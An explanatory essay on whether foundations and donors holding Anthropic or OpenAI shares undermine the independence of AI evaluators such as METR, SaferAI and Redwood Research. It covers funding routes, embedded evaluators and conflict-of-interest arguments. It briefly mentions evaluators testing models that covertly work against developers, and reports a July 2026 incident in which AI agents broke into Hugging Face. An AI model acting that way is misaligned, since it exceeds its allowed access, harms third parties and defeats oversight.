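# Whether mission-driven donors who hold shares in AI labs compromise or strengthen the independence of evaluators

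## The donors, their shares and the evaluators they fund

Labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their own products for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Outside organisations, called evaluators, do similar work. They run their own experiments on a lab's models, or read the lab's case that those models are safe and judge whether the evidence supports it. Some of the people and foundations that pay for outside testing also own shares in the labs, especially Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and have given those shares to charity or promised to. In 2026 an open dispute arose over whether such donors free evaluators from relying on the labs' money or make them indirectly dependent on the labs' financial success.

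### What an evaluator does and who can pay for it

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is at the centre of the dispute. It measures what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps) can do, from suggesting small code edits to conducting AI research on their own. More recently, it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It publishes the results and works with labs on risk assessments and incident investigations. Among other evaluators, Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, SaferAI grades companies on their safety practices, and Epoch AI tracks how capable models are becoming.

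A lab can also pay for evaluation itself, as Anthropic does in its partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). A lab that hires its evaluator can also dismiss it. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

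Governments already pay for some of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments move slowly and that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He adds that some of the existing testing organisations would not exist without philanthropy. Berger has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute for the organisations that Coefficient helped to start.

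Mission-driven donors are people and foundations that give money to reduce risks from AI rather than to earn a return. They appeal to evaluators because they do not sell the product being tested, and many say they want the tests to be hard. But several of the largest donors became rich, or much richer, by owning part of a lab.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) counts independence among the things an evaluator needs, meaning that it should hold no equity in the lab it evaluates and should not depend on that lab financially or operationally. This rule covers the evaluator's own holdings and income, whereas the dispute over donors concerns shares held by the evaluator's funders.

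Independence has two senses here. An evaluator has independence in fact if its findings would be the same without the interest in question. Nobody can observe this directly, because the report it would have written without that interest does not exist. An evaluator has independence in appearance if an informed outsider would have no reason to doubt its impartiality. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test of independence in appearance from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Staff are to write down the full details of a potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable person with no tie to METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

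Either sort of independence can exist without the other. A scrupulous team whose main donor holds a fortune in a lab's stock might reach the same findings it would have reached if the donor held none, but outsiders would still have reason to doubt them. A team with no financial conflict of interest might still go easy on a lab because its members are friends with the lab's staff or want to be invited back. Defenders and critics often fail to answer each other because defenders point to conduct and critics point to structure. Bak-Coleman writes that the concern is the structure of the relationships, including how the public perceives them, and not the intentions of individuals.

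Evaluations could be distorted without anyone giving an order. Donors may engage in motivated reasoning, unintentionally weighing evidence so that it supports the conclusion they have reason to want. In grantee anticipation, a funded organisation adjusts its work to what it thinks the funder wants, without being asked. Either effect should be stronger under single-funder dependence, where losing one funder would threaten the organisation. A shared blind spot is an error that several evaluators make because they have the same training, assumptions or social circle, and it could persist even if every financial tie disappeared.

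### Why the question became pressing in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposes that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with nearly the same access to systems and staff as an employee. They would verify that the lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whole training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cites the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks, and commits Anthropic to the step whatever other labs do. The passage names only one evaluator, METR.

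Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, answered with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Labs also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture followed on 18 September, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

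The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

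OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman had promised, because the evaluators get access to selected resources rather than the access an employee has.

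Who funds an evaluator matters more when the evaluator is embedded in a lab. A sceptic can often repeat an outside test of a public model, but when an evaluator works inside a lab and the lab redacts much of the evidence, readers have to take more of the conclusion on trust. That trust depends partly on who pays the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, tried to address this concern in an open letter asking labs to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman replied by asking who funds the twelve organisations.

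Anthropic went public at the same time. It published its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, so holdings that had been hard to sell and harder to value had a daily market price just as evaluators moved into its offices.

### Who holds the shares

Some links between these fortunes and the evaluators are better evidenced than others. A link is "documented" if the party concerned or an official filing records it, "reported" if a news outlet or another third party states it, and "alleged" if someone asserts it but no record yet confirms it.

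Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Good Ventures. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, the name covers both a foundation and an investment firm, Good Ventures LLC, which donates its earnings to the foundation. The foundation has no staff. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Smith, most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from their fortune. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who also co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

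Reports that Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic are undisputed. He also served as a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to a *New York Times* article of 19 November that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple's spokesman told the newspaper that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit.

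The best-known figures for the size of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic come from Bass (2026), a post on X that calls for a congressional investigation of the company. Bass alleges that the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. The later figure is at least plausible. Anthropic's private share price in October 2026 implied that the company was worth about $1 trillion, and $7.7 billion would be a little under 0.8 percent of that. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates Moskovitz's holding at 0.8 to 2.5 percent. If the top of that range were right, Bass's figure would be far too low.

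Longterm Wiki also differs from the spokesman on the transfer. It describes the $500 million as a portion of the stake, while he referred simply to the stake, and it dates the transfer to November 2025 rather than early that year. The spokesman had direct knowledge, so his date is more reliable. But the difference over how much was transferred leaves open whether the couple, or a company they own, kept some shares.

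Bass alleges that the shares are now held by the Good Ventures Foundation and make up most of its portfolio. The foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 lists assets worth $5.86 billion, including $2.41 billion in corporate stock and $2.34 billion in "other" investments. It also lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer. That return predates the transfer by well over a year, so it can neither confirm nor refute Bass's account. If the foundation's other assets stayed near their 2023 level, an added $7.7 billion would be more than half of the total, so the claim is arithmetically possible. The return for the year to June 2025 would show a transfer made early in 2025, provided that the unnamed nonprofit is the foundation. Without such a record, the transfer is reported, but its recipient and the shares' present value are alleged.

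Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The unsigned newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports this and adds that he is an observer on Anthropic's board. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made $150 million in grants since 2019, according to the essay. The size of Tallinn's current holding is not established, and it has had little scrutiny because public discussion has focused so heavily on Moskovitz. There is also no report that Tallinn has transferred shares to a nonprofit, as the Moskovitz spokesman described, so he may still own them personally.

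The essay's numbers may be unreliable. It describes $336 million in one place as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017, and in another as its spending on all causes since 2011. Smith's total of $7 billion contradicts the second description. The essay's statements about who funds whom are more specific, but they also rest on its own interpretation of the records.

Anthropic's seven founders own far more than either investor is known to hold. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts about 1.69 billion shares between them, worth $99.3 billion at the last private price before the listing. Each founder has promised 80 percent to philanthropy, or about $79.4 billion in all. In the winter before, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*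 had put the same promise at $37.8 billion. (Transformer covers the subject closely and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.)

Pledged equity means shares whose owner has promised to give them, or their proceeds, to charity. Such a pledge is weaker than a gift. According to the prospectus, the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no set timing or recipients. The founders may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor can advise where the money goes but can't take back the donated shares for personal use. If the spokesman's account is right, Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer take back their shares for personal use either, but the founders may still be able to keep most of theirs.

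Giving shares away would not end the founders' influence over the company either. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a structure in which a company that the founders control holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Sataua notes that a founder can stay in the controlling company by keeping only 2 percent of the ordinary shares held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away more than the pledge requires and still keep a say in the company.

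Anthropic's employees also pledge equity to charity, and the company matches their pledges with more equity. About half of the staff take part, according to *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the company had disclosed to prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments. No public breakdown gives the employees' total, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic told the Associated Press that about 20 percent of its shares would go to the "public good". If that includes the founders' pledges, which come to about 8 percent of the company, and the 5 percent in the new fund, then employees' pledges and the company's matches account for about 7 percent. At the October price, that would be about $70 billion, many times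 the alleged value of the Moskovitz and Tuna stake.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add 2 percent for every 50 percent by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. Sataua values the initial 5 percent at about $50 billion. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic's main example is help for workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic has ruled out using the equity for lobbying or political giving. The fund's legal form matters most for evaluators, because Anthropic chose to set it up as a limited liability company that it wholly owns instead of a separate charity. A grant from the fund would therefore be lab money, whatever its purpose, and an evaluator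 that refuses payment from labs would presumably have to refuse it.

OpenAI's counterpart is the OpenAI Foundation. Smith expects it and Coefficient Giving to be the two main vehicles for the philanthropy that follows the labs' stock-market listings. Both make grants in what the Foundation calls AI resilience. The Next Web observed of the same interview that the next tier of money for outside scrutiny comes from equity in the two labs under scrutiny. For the OpenAI Foundation, this describes future funding, since these accounts record no grant from it to any of the evaluators discussed below.

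### Which evaluators the money reaches

A shareholding matters to an evaluator only if some of the shareholder's money reaches the evaluator, or might. The most common claim is that Good Ventures funds METR. Bass's argument depends on this claim. Bass argues that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic because the organisations that fund METR depend on Anthropic stock, and many of them would fail if Anthropic did.

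METR's own account of its funding does not support the claim. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Since then it has received money from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and from foundations including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It also lists the UK's AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. The list ends with "many others", so a missing name does not prove that no money came. But since the list includes individual donors, it would be odd for it to omit one on whom the organisation depended.

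The grant history points to a smaller and older link. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and that METR then deliberately moved away from that source. None of these accounts gives both a sum and a year for any other payment from the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune to METR or its predecessor. The 2022 grant came well before the reported transfer of Anthropic shares to a nonprofit.

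Indirect funding is harder to rule out. Longview's and Effektiv Spenden's pooled funds pay out many donors' combined money in the fund's name, so METR's list does not show who contributed. Some of the couple's money could reach METR this way, but the public accounts do not show whether it does. The pools may soon also hold money from Anthropic employees, whose giving Transformer expects to benefit Longview and the Astralis Foundation, both on METR's list. METR does not accept donations made by lab employees or at their direction, but pooling makes it difficult to trace where any particular dollar came from.

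Bass goes further and writes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, which contradicts the claim if it refers to grants or fees. METR does accept significant free use of the labs' models, which would cost money to replace. The remaining claim is that many neighbouring organisations are funded from one fortune and that METR's staff have a stake in their survival. That may be true, but the evidence for it does not include a payment from Good Ventures to METR.

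The evidence that an Anthropic shareholder's private fortune helps pay for METR is stronger for Tallinn, whom Bass's post does not mention, than for Moskovitz. METR confirms that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to it, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn backs the fund. It is not known how large the grants were or how much of the money was Tallinn's own. METR has many other donors, so this link alone does not show that it depends on Tallinn's money.

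Tallinn's money matters more at SaferAI, where *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies him as the primary funder. SaferAI rates twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, against 65 criteria that it adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the rating method. According to the essay, SaferAI has published no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Of the traced cases of donor money reaching an evaluator, this one comes closest to the pattern that worries critics, in which an early investor in a lab is the main funder of an organisation that publishes a grade for that lab.

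Good Ventures money reaches one organisation that labs call on for outside analysis, Redwood Research, which studies methods for keeping AI systems under control. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach. Redwood depends on Coefficient more than METR does, and the grant came after the date the spokesman gave for the transfer of the Anthropic shares. But Redwood was analysing an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, so any influence from the donors' shares would have favoured a harsher analysis.

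There is little public evidence about the funding of Apollo Research and Transluce. Bak-Coleman describes many members of the AI Evaluator Forum as part of an ecosystem that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most measurable good. As an example of overlapping personnel, the essay cites Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. This overlap is a reason to ask about common assumptions, but it does not show that Transluce received a grant. Because the field has so few large donors, some money from Coefficient or Tallinn has very likely reached Apollo or Transluce at some point. However, the sums, dates and share of income needed to confirm this are not established for either organisation.

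Transformer reports that Epoch AI accepts money directly from large AI labs. Epoch measures those labs' progress, so this funding matters more than any interest its donors may have in Anthropic's share price. It is also not established that the shareholding donors have made any grant to Epoch. Among the newer assessors, Accenture and Goodfire are businesses. Accenture openly takes Anthropic's money, and Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

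Donors have not yet paid out the largest sums. Neither the founders' pledges nor the Public Benefit Fund has a named recipient among the evaluators, and no account traces a matched employee donation to an evaluator. Such funding is still a real prospect. Transformer quotes Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, as writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might serve as its external reviewers. The table shows the links based on the evidence available at the beginning of December 2026.

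| Donor | Holding | Route | Recipient | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic shares, moved to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025; $500 million then, over $7.7 billion by September 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research, $36 million | Transfer and grant reported; both values alleged by Bass |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | As above | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | METR's predecessor, about $1.5 million | Reported in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
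| Moskovitz and Tuna | As above | Direct grants or pooled funds | METR today | Alleged; neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient is on METR's list |
| Tallinn | Led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021; present stake not established | Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR, sum unknown | Fund's role documented by METR; Tallinn's backing of the fund reported |
| Tallinn | As above | Not specified | SaferAI, as primary funder | Reported in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
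| Anthropic's founders | About $99 billion before the listing, 80 percent pledged, revocable | Undecided | No evaluator named | Pledge documented in the prospectus |
| Anthropic's employees | Pledged shares with a company match; total unpublished | Possibly Longview, Astralis or Coefficient | No evaluator traced | Scheme reported; future routes are Transformer's forecast |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of Anthropic, about $50 billion | Company owned by the lab | No evaluator named | Documented by Anthropic |
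| OpenAI Foundation | Equity in OpenAI | Its own grants | No evaluator traced | Expected role reported by Smith |
| Any of the above | As above | Unknown | Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI | Not established; Epoch's income from labs reported by Transformer |

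## The case that these donors strengthen independent testing

Jaan Tallinn backs a fund that recommended grants to METR, and he also led the first large investment in Anthropic, a lab whose work frightens him. In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he defended his investments as a way to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups and hoped to steer AI towards safety from the inside. He argued for giving a seat on Anthropic's board to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rather than taking one himself. By the time of the article, he thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in research.

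Later, in an online exchange with a critic of Anthropic, Tallinn said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders raise money easily, so Anthropic would have found other investors. He also gives more when he is richer, and he thinks the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. This later defence is the relevant one for evaluators because it is about using the shares to fund people outside the lab. Tallinn admitted he had hesitated because investing might signal approval, but he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. Wei Dai, who took part in the exchange, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly for fear of becoming biased in its favour.

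### A missed danger would cost the donor more than a fallen share price

A donor who believes that badly controlled AI could kill everyone, including the donor, would see a drop in the share price as minor compared with a danger that testers missed. If the donor also believes that outside testing can catch such dangers in time, they have a strong reason to want harsh tests and honest reports.

Tallinn and Moskovitz seem to hold the first belief sincerely. On Steve Hsu's podcast, Tallinn warned of AI that could maintain and improve itself without human help, and compared humanity's prospects with those of species humans have driven extinct. In 2023 he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models, a limit that would have restricted Anthropic along with its rivals. In 2025 Moskovitz stepped down as chief executive of the software company Asana, partly to spend more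 time on AI safety and pandemic risk.

Moskovitz has also argued that safety is good for business. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, the interviewer asked whether his safety work conflicted with Asana's need to adopt AI quickly. Moskovitz answered that he expected something bad to happen with AI, that the reaction would hurt both Asana and the labs, and that going more slowly was the best solution. If he is right, a patient shareholder should want testers to find dangers early, if only to protect the investment.

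He was less sure about his own position as a board observer at Anthropic. He said there was a real tension, which he did not feel he had resolved, over whether a lab's research, including its safety research, also creates dangerous capabilities. He did not discuss whether owning shares might affect the testing he funds.

The most direct objection is that danger is rarely obvious. In an online discussion about Anthropic employees' shares, one participant doubted that people were right for the job if shares could sway their judgement when human survival was at stake. Another replied that people are so poor at measuring AI risk that they will seldom be able to tell whether survival is at stake in a given decision, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. This reply is strong because a donor's fear helps only if the donor recognises a finding as a warning. If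 an evaluator reports that a lab's monitoring is weaker than the lab had claimed, a donor with shares could sincerely find that less alarming than a donor without them would.

Tallinn's support for a cap on computing power is also weaker evidence than it appears. A cap would restrict every lab, whereas a damning report on Anthropic alone would help its competitors, so a shareholder could favour the cap and still be slow to believe the report.

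### Shares promised to charity buy no private comfort

Donors who have given away their shares do not profit personally when the price rises. Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman gave this as the reason for moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes the recipient as a nonprofit vehicle meant to reinvest the returns. The couple's record makes the explanation believable. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away at least half of their fortunes. By November 2025 they had donated more than $4 billion, including over $600 million that year.

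Other pledges have less of a track record, and Coacci notes that not every signatory of the Giving Pledge has followed through. But David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's newly rich staff to keep their promises eventually, because there is little else to do with so much money.

Coefficient Giving, which directs most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, also denies having a personal interest in Anthropic's success. When Smith mentioned the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation", Alexander Berger rejected the label and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as the other players. Its internal rules support his claim as it applies to staff. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests. Its lawyers can then call for an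 independent reviewer or recommend that the investigator withdraw. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

However, the policy defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. The public summary contains no rule about what the main donors own, or about shares held by a nonprofit they control. Moskovitz is also an involved donor. He told Stratechery that he left the top job at Asana partly because he had lacked the time to argue his side when he sometimes disagreed with the grantmaker's programme officers. Nothing suggests that he has pressed anyone over a grant to an evaluator, but the safeguards for staff do not cover him as a donor.

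The most detailed public argument about whether pledged equity biases people concerns Anthropic's employees. Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy that studied the risks of advanced AI, then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he committed to arranging his finances so that he would be comfortable if he quit or if Anthropic's shares lost value, and acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

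A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The commenter wrote that someone whose job includes assessing a model's character should take the basic precaution of making sure that judging the model unsafe won't cost them a fortune.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Choosing safety over sales could cost an employee with shares a lot of money, especially in a decision as large as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI. The shares might bias their judgement or give them interests that differ from the world's. He accepted that refusing equity would solve much of this problem, though a salary can also discourage people from making trouble.

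He weighed this against the good the money could do. He guessed that many people in effective altruism should be glad on balance that some Anthropic employees, including some who work on safety, had taken equity, though he said this depended on how much they gave and to whom. He also acknowledged that he valued financial security, career freedom and the ability to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and consider giving them up later.

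Carlsmith was unsure what the general rule should be. Anthropic could pay safety staff the same total amount in cash, which would remove the conflict without a pay cut. He worried that if safety staff instead had to give up their equity without compensation, researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to work on making models more capable.

Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models, gave a firmer defense of holding equity. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity and expects to donate most of the rest. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, Thomas wrote that the shares hardly affect their decisions and that the chance to direct the money to good ends is worth the risk. Thomas does not notice the shares mattering when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. Thomas believes that living in Berkeley or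 San Francisco distorts people's thinking about AI far more than equity does.

Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that there is none. Thomas agreed that outsiders could reasonably see a risk and did not have to take the assurance on trust.

Thomas also conceded that money pledged to charity is still a source of bias if its value depends on Anthropic's success. Thomas's own shares add little to this bias, because colleagues hold far more and would give to similar causes. Even without any equity, Thomas would have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to do well. Thomas meant this as a defense of taking shares, but it undercuts the idea that a pledge makes shares harmless. A donor who seeks no personal gain may still strongly want the company to succeed so that their causes get more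 money.

Anthropic's matching scheme increases the amount of charity money at stake. According to Thomas, the company gives three shares for every share that a relatively early employee pledges, on up to half of that person's equity. (Later employees get one for one, on up to a quarter.) An early employee with 100 shares who pledges 50 would therefore direct 200 to charity and keep 50. That is four times what the employee pledged, but it also ties four times as much charitable money to Anthropic's share price.

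### The realistic alternatives are worse

Tuna told Stanford PACS that companies have very strong commercial reasons to speed up AI and no comparable reasons to make sure people deploy it safely. Coefficient tries to fill that gap, in part by funding evaluations of dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack and biological research. Berger told Smith that you don't necessarily want companies regulating themselves. He also sees philanthropy as a way to train experts regulators could hire later.

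Supporters argue that somebody has to pay for testing, that labs would have a conflict of interest if they did, and that governments have been slow to do so. If mission-driven donors with shares withdrew, labs would control more of the testing or there would be less of it. On this view, critics are comparing these donors with an ideal funder who does not exist.

The argument that these donors strengthen independent testing holds only if donors without lab shares cannot or will not fill the gap. METR is the best available test of this, and its supporters are a broader group than we would expect if that were true. They range from large charitable foundations to the UK government, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient is among those named. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said that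 in practice it has usually been stricter than that, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Even with these restrictions, it became the evaluator that Anthropic named first and that OpenAI also brought in.

This does not prove that donors without shares could support the whole field. METR is unusually well known, and its list does not give amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much money it would have left without Tallinn's. Redwood Research and SaferAI appear to rely much more on donors who hold or have held Anthropic shares. Berger's point that such organisations depend on philanthropy is about donors in general, not donors with shares.

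Coefficient has had some success attracting other donors. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million, roughly a fifth, came from funders other than Good Ventures. But Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors over the past few years for global health and wellbeing, so much of the outside money probably did not go to AI safety.

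It is also hard to tell which donors have no stake in the labs. METR does not list its supporters' investments. One supporter, Schmidt Sciences, draws on the fortune Eric Schmidt made at Google, which owns a lab. Index funds can also include Google's parent company, so a foundation may own a little of a lab without having chosen to. How much of a funder's wealth is in a lab probably matters more than whether the funder has any stake at all.

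Donors close to the labs may have been hardest to replace in the early years. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was small and most people found the risks speculative. METR's predecessor took money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, before METR moved to other sources. This history is a stronger argument for using such donors to start evaluators that nobody else will fund than for relying on them once other funders are interested.

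Tuna argues that philanthropy is useful because donors are freer to take risks than governments, which must justify their decisions to voters, or businesses, which must justify theirs to shareholders. That freedom helped the field to start, but it also means that nobody can remove a donor who funds testing badly. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wants governments to do their own research into AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies. Public funding may have other faults, but it would come with public accountability.

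### Gains from AI can pay for scrutiny of AI

Donors could match one of the largest commitments a lab has made to evaluation by spending a small fraction of their new money on evaluators. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that donors who spent a tenth of this each year would give away around $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. One percent of that would be $400 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to put at least $2 billion into evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year on average.

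Giving has already begun to rise. Coefficient's total grew by more than half in 2025, and Smith reports it is on course to give $2 billion in 2026. A participant in a forum thread started by Eric Dalva quoted Moskovitz as confirming "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said about half of his giving is not in the fund's figures.

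Tallinn also argues in his policy that if AI advances faster than expected, shares in the labs should rise, and their owners will have more to spend on safety just when the danger is growing. A donor who held only government bonds would not have more to give in that case.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, also sees an advantage in money from people inside the industry. He told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic employees paying to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. But he also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability mechanisms.

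However, these donors could give very little of this money to testing. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, about half of what Coefficient expects to give this year. That may well be an excellent use of the money, but it shows that the total is a poor guide to what evaluators will receive.

The evaluators' own rules are another obstacle. Much of the expected new wealth belongs to Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive and president. METR could not take money directly from lab executives without abandoning a restriction that helps make it credible. Anthropic's safety policy also calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company.

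The donors' money may also be unavailable when evaluators need it. Tallinn acknowledged that he could not easily sell his startup shares, so his policy would work badly if dangerous AI arrived very soon. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November should ease that problem as its shareholders become free to sell. But the share price could still fall, and Coefficient has said that much of the funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets". Rapid progress in AI would probably raise the value of those assets, but a serious finding about Anthropic's models could lower it. Evaluators that relied on this money might then have less to spend just after showing that more testing was needed.

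## The case that these donors compromise independent testing

A report that lowered Anthropic's share price would also shrink some of the fortunes that fund such reports. Critics start from this fact but disagree about how it would distort testing. Motivated reasoning might lead a donor to sincerely misjudge which evaluators deserve money, and this would show in the pattern of grants. An evaluator might soften its work unasked because it anticipates what donors want, and this would show in what it chose to study and publish. Friendships with lab staff could lead testers to soften their work too, even at an evaluator that takes no money from shareholders. The public might also stop trusting evaluators, even if all their findings are correct.

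### How shares could influence testing without any instruction

In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant guessed that Anthropic equity worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more might go to the movement's causes. Another thought this gave the movement a conflict of interest, though they found it a little awkward to say that of a movement. Its members believe their allies hold vast wealth in one company and hope those allies will spend it on the movement's goals. Members might therefore go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI too harshly, or shade policy proposals in Anthropic's favour.

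The commenter also warned that people might hesitate to criticise Anthropic because their present or future funders have ties to it, even if those funders would never punish criticism. The commenter similarly would not treat effective altruists as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The movement does little work on either subject, but judging AI companies is central to its work.

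There is little public evidence that shares have biased a donor's decisions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has affected grants by Coefficient Giving, which he co-founded, but adds that no mechanism ensures that it can't. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because bias would show most clearly in rejected applications, which outsiders rarely see. The claim about mechanisms is overstated, since Coefficient has conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

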